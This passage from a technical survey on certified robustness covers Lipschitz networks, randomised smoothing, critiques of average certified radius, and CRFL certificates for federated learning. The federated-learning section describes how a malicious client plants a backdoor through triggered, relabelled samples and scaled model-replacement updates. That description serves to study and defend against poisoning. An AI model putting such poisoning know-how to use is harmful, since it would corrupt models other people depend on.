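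### Layers that preserve distance

If every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, their product is also 1, however deep the network. The simplest way to achieve this is to divide each weight matrix W by its spectral norm, but this can shrink the differences between inputs. Suppose the resulting matrix preserves lengths in one direction and halves them in another. After ten such layers, differences in the second direction are about 1,000 times smaller. The bound of 1 is still valid, but if two classes differ only in that direction, almost none of the difference remains to produce a margin.

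Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, and then for any vector v

‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀv = ‖v‖²

so the layer preserves every distance exactly. In a stack of orthogonal layers, the product of the constants is the true constant.

The activation functions should preserve length too. ReLU turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), reducing its length from 5 to 3. A common replacement, MinMax, sorts numbers in pairs, which changes their order but not the length of the vector. Nevertheless, Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual networks with ReLU and a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function with the same constant and a single output. They know of no such result for any design with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

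The remaining difficulty is keeping W orthogonal during training. One approach adds a penalty for the difference between WᵀW and the identity, but this only makes W nearly orthogonal. Another trains an unrestricted matrix θ and sets W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. For a two-by-two matrix, θ − θᵀ has one free number, t, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t, so the layer is orthogonal for any value of t. But each training step has to recompute the exponential and its effect on the gradients. A third approach, manifold optimisation, moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

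All these designs exclude standard attention, the central layer in transformers and today's language models. Attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Some variants have a finite constant, but the bound for the best-known version grows with sequence length. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

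### Training for margin

A network with L = 1 and tiny margins gets valid but useless certificates, so training has to enlarge the margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues do this by adding √2 cL to the score of every class except the correct one before computing the training error, where c is the radius they want to certify. For c = 0.5 and L = 1, they add 0.71, so the correct class must lead by more than that to still have the highest score. If c is too large, the function that minimises the training error returns the same scores for every input.

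An ordinary network could meet the handicap by scaling up all its scores, but a network with L fixed at 1 cannot, so its margin is limited. If two images from different classes lie a distance d apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than d, because the boundary must pass between them. Later training methods differ mainly in how they distribute the margin. One bases the handicap on each image's runner-up class instead of treating all rival classes alike. Another reduces the pressure on images whose certified radius already exceeds the target, which frees capacity for the rest.

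### How LipNeXt is built

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) combines these ideas in networks with one to two billion parameters. Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million, which the paper attributes largely to the computation needed to keep matrices orthogonal.

LipNeXt uses manifold optimisation, in which each training step multiplies the current orthogonal matrix X by exp(A), where A is a small matrix computed from the gradient and satisfying Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices, so X stays orthogonal. Large networks need small training steps, which make A small enough to approximate exp(A) with a few terms of its power series. When A's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2. They add terms for larger updates and compute the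 full exponential when the norm reaches 1.

Cutting off the series introduces a small error. For a two-by-two rotation at the 0.05 threshold, the shortened series increases lengths by about 2 parts in 10 million, which could add up over a long training run. LipNeXt therefore replaces every X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. This step takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once, at the end of each pass through the training data.

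Training also uses a known stabilising method that periodically averages the current weights with earlier ones. Averaging orthogonal matrices directly can produce a matrix that isn't orthogonal, since the average of I and −I is zero. Hu and colleagues instead add up the updates made since the earlier matrix, halve the sum and apply it to that matrix.

An image network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions. Most do this with convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues state a theorem that a convolution on a single channel (one layer of numbers the size of the image) preserves all distances only if exactly one weight is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip the sign of every value. The theorem assumes that values shifted off one edge reappear at the opposite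 edge.

A convolution preserves distances only if its row of weights is at right angles to every shifted copy of itself. If two or more weights are non-zero, a copy can be shifted until only its first non-zero weight overlaps with the last non-zero weight of the original. Their product isn't zero, so the two rows are not at right angles. This argument requires an image about twice as wide as the row of weights. On a row of three pixels, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 preserve every distance, so the theorem is false as stated for very small images. This exception does not affect LipNeXt's certificates, which require only that shifts preserve distances.

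LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions and uses shifts. One block of the network works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart. This does not change the distance between two inputs.
2. Mix the channels at each position with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels one step in each of the four directions and leave the other three quarters in place.
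4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, then apply a second orthogonal matrix M and add a constant.
5. Replace three quarters of the channels with their absolute values and leave the rest unchanged.

No step increases distances. The absolute values in the last step make the block non-linear, and after a suitable rotation they can reproduce MinMax exactly. After the final block, the network reduces each channel to its l2 norm over all positions. This reduction also has Lipschitz constant 1.

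Without the shifts, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 23 percentage points, because the network could not combine different parts of the image. Shifting every channel lowered it by 6 points, perhaps because the network then no longer kept information about where features had been.

Hu and colleagues train in a 16-bit number format to save time and memory. Brau and colleagues point out that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic used throughout the pipeline, not just in the final certification step.

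### Refusing to answer near the boundary

No useful classifier can be robust at every input, because some inputs lie right next to a decision boundary. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, address this by letting the classifier abstain. They call a classifier globally robust at distance ε if no two inputs within ε of each other get different classes, not counting abstention as a class. Such a classifier must abstain in a band at least ε wide between its classes.

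Their design, GloRo, adds an "abstain" option to the list of classes. Its score is the highest that any rival class could reach, relative to the leading class, after a perturbation of size ε. In the simplest version, which uses one constant L for the whole list of scores, the abstain score is the runner-up's score plus √2 Lε. The earlier example had scores of 2.0 and 0.8 and L = 1. For ε = 0.5, the abstain score is 0.8 + 0.71 = 1.51, which is below 2.0, so the network outputs the leading class. For ε = 0.9, it is 2.07, so the network abstains. Whenever GloRo outputs a class other than "abstain", the margin certificate holds at radius ε.

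Running this check at ε/2 is enough to make the classifier globally robust at distance ε. Suppose two inputs lie within ε of each other and both get an answer. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so both certificates cover it. The original classifier gives the midpoint only one class, so the two answers must agree. This holds for every such pair, including any an attacker chooses, but the attacker can still force an abstention.

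The same construction also helps in training. "Abstain" is never the correct label, so standard training penalises the network whenever it abstains on a training image. Training can lower this penalty by increasing the network's margin or reducing its steepness.

Leino and colleagues prove that one global Lipschitz constant can certify as much as local ones, which many researchers had doubted. If local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, some other classifier certifies the same points, with the same classes, using one global constant. Points with different classes must lie more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need two classes. For two classes, the new classifier gives each location the class of the nearest point in the set, and its score is the distance to the boundary between the classes. This score has Lipschitz constant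 1, and every point in the set is more than ε from the boundary, so every point is certified. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a classifier or that it will be accurate on new inputs.

In practice, training made the bounds reasonably tight. Leino and colleagues tested this by searching for pairs of inputs whose scores differed as much as possible relative to the distance between them. The steepest change they found was 83% of the computed bound on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about 70% on CIFAR-10, and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The bounds were therefore at most about twice the true constant, whereas the layer product can be too large by orders of magnitude for an ordinary network. Even so, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would rise from 58% to 64% if the steepest change found there were the true constant.

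### Smoothing is a Lipschitz bound too

The smoothing certificate follows from the same reasoning about margins, if we measure the votes on the right scale. Let p be the share of noisy copies on which the base classifier returns a given class. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, bound how fast p can change as the input moves. Per unit of distance, the change is at most

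φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The limit is about 0.40/σ when the vote is even and only 0.027/σ when p is 0.99. A lopsided vote can therefore change only slowly.

Replacing p with Φ⁻¹(p) makes the bound constant. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which cancels the factor φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) in the bound on the slope of p. The transformed score therefore has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier. The top class's transformed score can fall no faster than 1/σ per unit of distance, and the runner-up's can rise no faster than that, so the gap between them closes at a rate of at most 2/σ. Dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the radius from the smoothing theorem.

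The change of scale increases the radius. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the transformed scores give the familiar radius of 0.64. The same argument applied to the vote shares themselves, whose largest slope is 0.40/σ, gives 0.50. Its maximum at this σ is 0.63, for a unanimous vote, whereas the radius from the transformed scores grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

One run of a Lipschitz network gives the exact scores, so its certificate is deterministic, but the designer has to work to keep the Lipschitz constant small. With smoothing, the choice of σ fixes the constant, but the certifier has to estimate the scores, so the certificate is statistical.

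Leino and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in under half a second with GloRo, while randomised smoothing took more than ten hours. The Lipschitz constant depends only on the network's weights, so they could compute it once, after training.

A deterministic proof can still fail because of a software error. Brau and colleagues report that the team behind a formally verified certifier for such networks found exploitable flaws in the original GloRo program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for a larger share of the images.

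A useful Lipschitz certificate also usually requires a network designed and trained for the purpose, whereas smoothing can use a transformer that someone else trained.

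## How much can be certified today, and at what cost?

On ImageNet, randomised smoothing now certifies almost three times as many photographs as Lipschitz networks do at an l2 radius of 1.0. On CIFAR-10's small images, the two methods certify roughly the same share at short radii, and the best Lipschitz network makes far fewer mistakes on unaltered images.

The smoothing figures below come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). The Lipschitz figures are for LipNeXt, the network Hu and colleagues built from distance-preserving layers. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly.

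| Test set | Method | l2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Noise level σ | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 0.5 | 74% | 79% | 0.5 | 552M denoiser, 87M classifier |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 1.0 | 64% | 79% | 0.5 | same |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 2.0 | 40% | 68% | 1.0 | same |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 3.0 | 29% | 68% | 1.0 | same |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | 0.14 | 41% | 57% | none | 2 billion |
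| ImageNet | Lipschitz | 1.0 | 22% | 41% | none | 2 billion |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 0.25 | 70% | 75% | 0.5 | 50M denoiser, small classifier |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 0.5 | 63% | 75% | 0.5 | same |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 1.0 | 47% | 75% | 0.5 | same |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 0.14 | 82% | 93% | none | 512M |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 0.28 | 69% | 93% | none | 512M |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 0.42 | 56% | 93% | none | 512M |

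Hedayatnia's group reports the best result across several noise levels at each radius. The σ values in the table are inferred from the ordinary accuracies and the maximum certifiable radius, which is about 3.2σ for the 10,000 noisy copies they used. The ImageNet figures at radii 1.0 and 3.0 therefore come from two different classifiers, and a user has to choose one.

The certified accuracies were measured on only 100 ImageNet photographs and 500 CIFAR-10 images, so sampling error alone is about 9 percentage points either way on ImageNet and 4 on CIFAR-10. The lead over Lipschitz networks on ImageNet is much too large to be luck, but the 6-point gain over an earlier diffusion method at radius 0.5 might be partly luck.

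The gain comes from changing how the classifier is trained. A diffusion model used as a denoiser sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and produces an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore draw Gaussian noise, adjust it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images.

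### Progress since 2019

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) evaluated the original smoothing method in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* and found that it certified 37% of ImageNet photographs at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. The current figures are 64% and 29%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 22% to 47%.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 has changed less. In a comparison table from Hedayatnia's group, a 2019 smoothing method trained on adversarial examples reaches 63.4%, while the group's own method reaches 62.8%.

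Lipschitz networks started with lower accuracy than smoothing on ImageNet. The earlier network that Hu's group uses for comparison certified 14% at radius 1.0 and classified only 19% of unaltered photographs correctly. Much of the improvement since then comes from larger networks. In trials on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer network to four times as many parameters added between 3 and 4 points at radius 1.0, while quadrupling its depth to 128 layers added less than 1 point. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points, so increasing size alone looks like a slow way to catch up with smoothing.

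More training data also raises certified accuracy. With the same 256-million-parameter network, adding images generated by a diffusion model raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.42 from 43% to 55%. Without those images, increasing network size improved accuracy on unaltered images but reduced certified accuracy at the larger radii, a sign of overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

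Choosing the noise level separately for each image, as dual smoothing does, lets one system cover both short and long radii, but it has not produced the highest certified accuracy at any single radius. The 15.6% relative gain that Sun and colleagues report at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is a rise from 39% to 45%. On ImageNet, an ordinary smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 certifies 52% of images at radius 1.0 and none at radius 2.0, while the dual version certifies 48% and 17%.

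### What the radii mean in a photograph

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. With brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 could do any one of the following:

- change every number by a third of one brightness level, out of 255
- change about 16,000 numbers, one in nine, by a single level
- change a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by about 7 levels
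- change one number by half the full range

Nobody would notice the first two, and few people would notice the third. A budget of 3.0, the largest in the table, allows a change of 2 levels everywhere or 44 levels across the patch. The 44-level change would be visible on a plain background, but it is far too small to cover part of the picture with a sticker.

When a change is spread evenly over an image, the same radius allows a larger change to each value in a smaller image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.5 allows each to change by 2.3 levels, seven times as much as in the photograph.

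### Computation, training and design

Certification takes most of the computation in smoothing. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images by the 2019 procedure, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor of that time.

Processors have since become faster, but models have become larger. In the dual-smoothing experiments, certifying one CIFAR-10 image by the standard procedure, with a diffusion denoiser and 10,000 copies, took 14 seconds on an RTX 4090, a fast consumer card. At that rate, the 10,000 test images would take 39 hours. Some substitutes need less computation, including the single-pass method of Park and colleagues, but its guarantee holds only on average over randomly drawn inputs.

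A Lipschitz network gives a prediction and its certificate in one pass, so certification adds almost no computation when the network is used. The main burdens are in training and design. Training the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt on ImageNet takes about 18 minutes per epoch on eight H100 processors, and the designer has to give up standard attention and use layers with a known Lipschitz constant. Smoothing works with any architecture but usually depends on training with noise or on a denoiser. Lin and colleagues argue that this dependence weakens the claim that smoothing can protect any already trained model.

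Hu and colleagues also object that smoothing certificates can be wrong, and they consider even a failure rate below 0.1% unacceptable in security-critical uses. They say a lower rate would require many more noisy copies, but this overstates the increase. For a unanimous vote, the lower bound p satisfies pⁿ = α, so reducing the failure probability α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. With the number of copies fixed at 100,000, the same reduction in α lowers the largest radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Smoothing can't reduce the failure probability to zero, but it can make it very small with moderately more computation. The 10,000 or more passes per certificate are a greater obstacle in practice.

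### Small changes to every pixel

All the radii above are l2 radii. Many attacks instead use an l-infinity limit, which allows a small change to every pixel at once, and l2 certificates cover little of that threat when images are large.

An l2 certificate of radius R also covers every l-infinity perturbation of size up to R/√d, where d is the number of entries in the input. If no entry of a perturbation exceeds ε in absolute value, the squares of its entries add up to at most dε², so its l2 norm is at most ε√d. The square root of d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

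| Certified l2 radius | Guaranteed l-infinity radius, CIFAR-10 | Guaranteed l-infinity radius, 224 by 224 photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 0.33 levels |
| 1.0 | 4.6 levels | 0.66 levels |
| 3.0 | 13.8 levels | 2.0 levels |

Attacks commonly use an l-infinity budget of 8 levels. On CIFAR-10 this corresponds to an l2 radius of 1.74, and the best smoothed classifiers in the 2024 evaluation certify about 23% of test images at 1.75. On the photograph it corresponds to 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, certifying that radius would require noise with a standard deviation of σ = 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

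With Gaussian noise, the smoothing radius is already the largest that the vote shares can support in every direction, including the one in which every pixel changes by the same amount. Since a better analysis of the same votes cannot increase this radius, any improvement would have to come from a different kind of noise.

A simple argument suggests that replacing Gaussian noise with another distribution fails too. If an attacker raises each of an image's d numbers by ε, the average brightness also rises by ε. Independent noise with standard deviation s on each number, whatever its distribution, gives that average a standard deviation of only s/√d, because independent errors largely cancel. If s is much smaller than ε√d, a base classifier that looks only at average brightness can tell the original from the altered image on nearly every noisy copy, so the vote can change completely. A certificate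 that holds for every base classifier therefore needs s to be of the order of ε√d, the scale that Gaussian noise already requires.

Three groups proved more general versions in 2020:

- Aounon Kumar's group assumed that the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels. For a broad class of such distributions, they proved that the largest certifiable l-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and that Gaussian noise does as well as any of them up to a constant factor.
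- Avrim Blum's group allowed any noise distribution but required it to protect every possible base classifier. They proved that the noise on 99% of the pixels must then grow in proportion to ε√d, for a fixed gap between the top two classes.
- Greg Yang's group assumed that the certifier uses only the statistics of the votes. They proved that no such method can keep useful certified accuracy in high dimension beyond an l-infinity radius of order 1/√d.

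There are two possible ways around these results. First, a certifier can use more information than the votes, such as a known limit on how fast the base classifier changes. Second, the theorems set a minimum size for the noise, but the harm that noise does depends on the image. Doubling an image's width and height doubles √d, but it also gives the classifier four copies of each pixel to average, which halves the effective noise. If real photographs were that redundant, σ could grow with √d without doing more harm.

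Larger images seem to tolerate more noise, but not in proportion to √d, where d is the input dimension. With noise of standard deviation σ = 1.0, one diffusion-based smoothed classifier keeps 56% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and a similar one keeps 48% on CIFAR-10, although √d is seven times larger for ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it gives no sign that σ could also be seven times larger for ImageNet.

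High dimension can also limit l2 certificates. Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d, so if a class occupies a bounded region around an input, a large enough σ moves almost every noisy copy outside the region and the class loses the vote. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses simple regions of this kind and finds that the largest certified radius over all choices of σ falls as the dimension rises.

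The √d conversion also applies to the l2 certificates of Lipschitz networks. The theorems about noise do not cover these networks, and a designer can bound their Lipschitz constant in the l-infinity norm from the start.

### Averages that favour easy inputs

A certifier produces one radius per test image, so researchers have to summarise thousands of radii. They can plot certified accuracy at several radii as a curve, or report the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. The ACR equals the area under the certified accuracy curve.

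Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should stop using ACR to evaluate smoothing. They start with a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Since every noisy copy of an image gets the same class, the certified radius on images of that class grows without limit as the number of copies increases, and so does the classifier's ACR.

A classifier that always returns the same class can have a higher average certified radius (ACR) than a much better classifier. One comparison uses σ = 1 and a test set split evenly between two classes, where the better classifier returns the right class on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. With 100 copies per image, the better classifier has a slightly higher ACR, at 0.756 to 0.750. With 200 copies, the constant classifier leads by 0.913 to 0.909, and it stays ahead with any larger number. At the usual 100,000 copies, the constant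 classifier's ACR is about 1.9, while the better classifier's can never exceed 1.28.

The cause is the shape of the radius formula. Raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising it from zero to 76%. Raising it from 10% to 49% adds nothing, because the image is still misclassified. Tuning a training method for ACR therefore gains most by raising the vote share of images the model already classifies well.

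On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, plain training with Gaussian noise gives an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.56 and an ordinary accuracy of 69%. CAT-RS, the best earlier method by ACR, raises ACR to 0.76 but lowers accuracy to 62%. Sun's group found the same loss of accuracy on hard images with every specialised training method they examined. Of the 13 papers they surveyed from leading conferences, ten customised the model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

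To test their explanation, they tried to raise ACR by neglecting hard images on purpose. They made three changes to plain Gaussian training. They discarded training images with low vote shares after a warm-up period, trained more often on the easiest remaining images, and chose noise that made images harder to classify. This gave the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tried. On ImageNet it reproduced between 85% and 97% of the gain that specialised methods had made over plain training.

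Those gains still have some value despite the experiment. At radius 1.5, the deliberately biased classifier certifies 29% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 9% for plain training, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii. They object that a single average hides which inputs do worse as a result. They give the example of a face recognition system that scores well on ACR although it has never learned some difficult faces.

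They recommend replacing ACR with certified accuracy at each radius, using the best noise level for that radius, as in the figures from Hedayatnia's group. When the number of noisy copies may vary, they recommend publishing the whole distribution of vote shares, estimated from about 100,000 copies per image. One model is clearly better than another if, for every threshold between 50% and 100%, a larger fraction of its test images has a vote share above that threshold. The distribution also shows how many images lie near or below 50%, where the certified radius is close to zero or there is no certificate.

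## How does one certificate cover features, samples and clients in federated learning?

The certificates so far apply to an attacker who alters an input to a trained model. In federated learning, an attacker can also take part in training. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gave the first certificate against backdoors planted this way. It measures the whole attack by how far the model's parameters move as a result, so altered features, poisoned samples and malicious clients all count against a single limit.

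### Federated averaging and the planted backdoor

Federated averaging is the standard way to combine the clients' updates. A round has three steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters w to the clients.
2. Each client i starts from w, takes a number of training steps on its own data, arrives at parameters wᵢ and sends back the update wᵢ − w.
3. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to its model: w + Σ aᵢ(wᵢ − w).

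The weights aᵢ add up to one and may depend on how much data each client has. The server never sees the data, so it cannot check what a client trained on.

A model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but returns a class of the attacker's choice when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner of an image. A malicious client plants a backdoor by adding the trigger to some of its training samples, changing their labels to the chosen class and training on the mixture. In the loan data that Xie and colleagues used, the trigger was a slight increase in two features that count overdue accounts.

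Averaging dilutes such an attack. If 20 clients have equal weights, one of them moves the shared model only a twentieth of the way towards its own model. In an attack known as model replacement, the attacker therefore multiplies its update before sending it. Late in training the honest updates largely cancel out, so a factor of 20 puts the shared model roughly where the attacker wants it. One round is enough to plant the backdoor, although honest training in later rounds tends to weaken it.

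### Clip, add noise, vote

CRFL, short for Certifiably Robust Federated Learning, changes only what the server does. After averaging the updates in round t, the server clips the model, scaling all the parameters down to an l2 norm of ρₜ if their norm exceeds that limit. It then adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σₜ to every parameter and sends the noisy model out for the next round. After the last round, it clips the model but adds no noise.

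To classify a test input, the server makes many noisy copies of the final model (1,000 in the experiments) and returns the class that most of them predict. This is randomised smoothing with noise added to the parameters instead of the pixels, which Xie and colleagues call parameter smoothing. The server can reuse the same copies for every input, but then one unlucky draw of noise can make several certificates wrong at once.

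The vote count gives a lower bound p_A on the leading class's share and an upper bound p_B on the runner-up's. With 1,000 copies and an error tolerance of 0.001, the method gets these bounds by lowering the leading class's observed share and raising the runner-up's by about 6 percentage points each. If the bounds overlap, the server abstains.

### The theorem

Suppose R malicious clients attack together in one round. The smoothed model returns the same class for a test input as it would have without the poisoning if

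R · Σᵢ (aᵢ γᵢ τᵢ ηᵢ sᵢ ‖δᵢ‖)² ≤ −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²) · σ² / (2L²K)

The sum runs over the malicious clients. The quantities are:

| Level | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | ‖δᵢ‖ | l2 size of the change that attacker i makes to a training sample |
| Sample | sᵢ | share of altered samples in each of the attacker's training batches |
| Client | R | number of attackers |
| Client | aᵢ, γᵢ | the attacker's weight in the average, and the factor that multiplies its update |
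| Client | τᵢ, ηᵢ | number of local training steps, and their size (the learning rate) |
| Server | σ | noise in the round of the attack |
| Server | K | product of 2Φ(ρₜ/σₜ) − 1 over all later rounds |
| Model | L | limit on how fast the training gradient changes as a sample changes |

If all attackers use triggers of the same size, solving for that size gives a certified radius. One can also fix the trigger and solve for the share of poisoned samples or the number of attackers.

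The server measures p_A and p_B on the model it has, which may be poisoned. If the vote is decisive enough, the theorem shows that the clean model would have given the same answer. The radius limits the trigger in the training data but not the test input. When a test input contains the trigger, the certificate means that the model gives the same answer a clean model would have given for that input.

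### Why the two models stay close

The proof compares the real training run with a hypothetical clean one. Altering a share s of the samples in a batch changes the average gradient by at most sL‖δ‖. Over τ local steps of size η, the attacker's model drifts at most 2ητsL‖δ‖ from its clean counterpart. Multiplying this limit by the scaling factor and the weight bounds the attacker's effect on the shared model. The honest clients' updates are the same in both runs, so they cancel.

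The server then adds Gaussian noise, so each shared model follows a Gaussian distribution. If the means of two such distributions are a distance D apart, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them (the Rényi divergence of order 1) is D²/(2σ²).

In every later round, both runs go through the same honest training, clipping and noise, and identical processing cannot increase the divergence. Clipping also keeps the two models within 2ρₜ of each other, so their noisy versions always overlap a little, and this overlap multiplies the divergence by at most 2Φ(ρₜ/σₜ) − 1, which is less than 1. The leading class cannot lose the vote while the divergence stays below −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²). Combining these limits gives the theorem.

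In principle, the certified radius grows without limit as honest rounds accumulate. With the settings in the experiments, it effectively does not grow, because the clipping limit was at least 200 times the noise, and at that ratio the factor differs from 1 only after more than 8,000 decimal places. Exact arithmetic would make no practical difference, although Xie and colleagues attribute the lack of growth to numerical precision. At a ratio of 2, fifty rounds would roughly triple the radius. But an MNIST model of the kind they trained has 7,840 weights, so the noise would be about 44 times as long as the longest parameter vector clipping allows.

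The proof also has a gap, because it treats the final model as random over all the noise since the attack, while the server counts votes around the one model it trained. For the convex models that the theorem covers, a simpler argument closes the gap. If the clean run gets the same noise as the real one and the learning rate is small enough, an honest training step never moves the two models further apart, and neither does averaging or clipping. The final models are therefore at least as close as they were just after the attack, and the certificate holds with K = 1 if the voting noise is no smaller than σ. The same reasoning halves the local drift, so the certified radius could be twice as large.

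### How the levels trade off

This example uses the default MNIST settings, with equal weights for the 20 clients. One attacker alters 5 images in every batch of 100, takes 30 local steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and multiplies its update by 10. The attack comes in round 10, with a clipping limit ρ of 3 and σ of 0.01. For this model, Xie and colleagues derive L = √(2 + 2ρ + ρ²), which is 4.12. We assume the vote on a test image gives p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.1.

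The logarithm in the theorem comes to 0.316, which lets the two models lie σ√(2 × 0.316), or 0.0080, apart. The attacker's factors multiply to 0.05 × 10 × 30 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00075. Doubling this and multiplying by L shows that each unit of trigger size moves the model by 0.0062. The certified radius is 0.0080/0.0062, or 1.29. Changing one or two of the settings gives:

| Change | Certified trigger size |
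|---|---|
| None | 1.29 |
| 10 altered images per batch | 0.64 |
| Two attackers | 0.64 |
| Five attackers, each altering 1 image per batch | 1.29 |
| An attacker with weight 0.2 instead of 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Update multiplied by 100 | 0.13 |
| 40 clients, still one attacker | 2.57 |
| Twice the noise, if the vote stays the same | 2.57 |

When attackers are identical, only the product matters, so five clients with one altered image each count the same as one client with five. A client's weight counts in the same way, so an attacker who can choose which client to corrupt has a reason to choose a heavily weighted one.

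With the trigger size of 0.1 used in the experiments, the same vote would withstand one attacker who poisons 64% of each batch, or twelve attackers, a majority of the clients, who each poison 5%. The theorem holds for a majority only because it assumes that each attacker trains in the prescribed way on slightly altered samples, so it doesn't cover a client that sends an arbitrary update.

### Results on digits, letters and loans

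Xie and colleagues tested CRFL with multi-class logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights. They used three datasets: MNIST, its extension EMNIST with 47 classes of digits and letters, and about 1.8 million Lending Club loans in nine repayment categories. They split the loans among clients by US state, so the clients' data differed, and split the images at random. They certified 5,000 test images from MNIST and 10,000 samples from each of the other two datasets.

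Putting their default settings into the theorem, with one attacker and equal weights, gives these radii:

| Data | Clients | Altered share of each batch | Local steps | Update multiplied by | Radius, 70% against 10% | Radius, all 1,000 copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 5% | 30 | 10 | 1.29 | 1.99 |
| EMNIST | 50 | 2.5% | 70 | 20 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| Loans | 20 | 5% | 143 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

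The last column gives the largest radius that can be certified with 1,000 copies, and certified accuracy is zero beyond it. The radius is smallest for the loan data, mainly because each client takes so many local steps.

In the experiments, certified radii shrank with more attackers, more poisoned samples or stronger scaling, and grew with more clients. This was largely predictable because these quantities appear in the formula. The effects on accuracy were less predictable. More noise during training allowed larger radii but lowered accuracy, while the noise used for voting did little harm. Longer training raised certified accuracy without raising the largest radius, probably because better models produce clearer majorities in the vote. Results were similar on test inputs that contained the trigger.

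They also trained clean and poisoned MNIST models side by side, with one attacker active in round 20, 40 or 60. The distance between the two models shrank after each attack, as the argument about later rounds implies.

Replacing the average with a geometric median, which gives outlying updates less weight, produced much larger radii. These radii are less reliable than they look, because the proof cancels the honest clients' updates by assuming that their weights are the same with and without the attack. A server that sets weights by inspecting the updates may weight honest clients differently after an attack, and the theorem has no term for that difference.

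### What the certificate assumes

The certificate requires the server to be honest and follow the procedure. The attackers must all attack in the same round and train honestly in every other round, although Xie and colleagues suggest that their analysis could be repeated for attacks at regular intervals. Each trigger must be within the certified size. The training loss must be convex and smooth, and its gradient must change at a limited rate as the data change. The learning rate must be small enough for the curvature of the loss. The convexity requirement excludes ordinary neural networks, for which a useful value of L is also hard to compute.

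The server cannot observe several quantities in the formula, including the number of attackers, their scaling factors and their shares of poisoned samples, so it has to assume values for them. CRFL clips the combined model rather than each client's update, so it does not enforce the assumed scaling. The proof also assumes that the attackers multiply their honest updates by the same factors in the hypothetical clean run. The certificate therefore covers harm from altered samples but not from the scaling itself.

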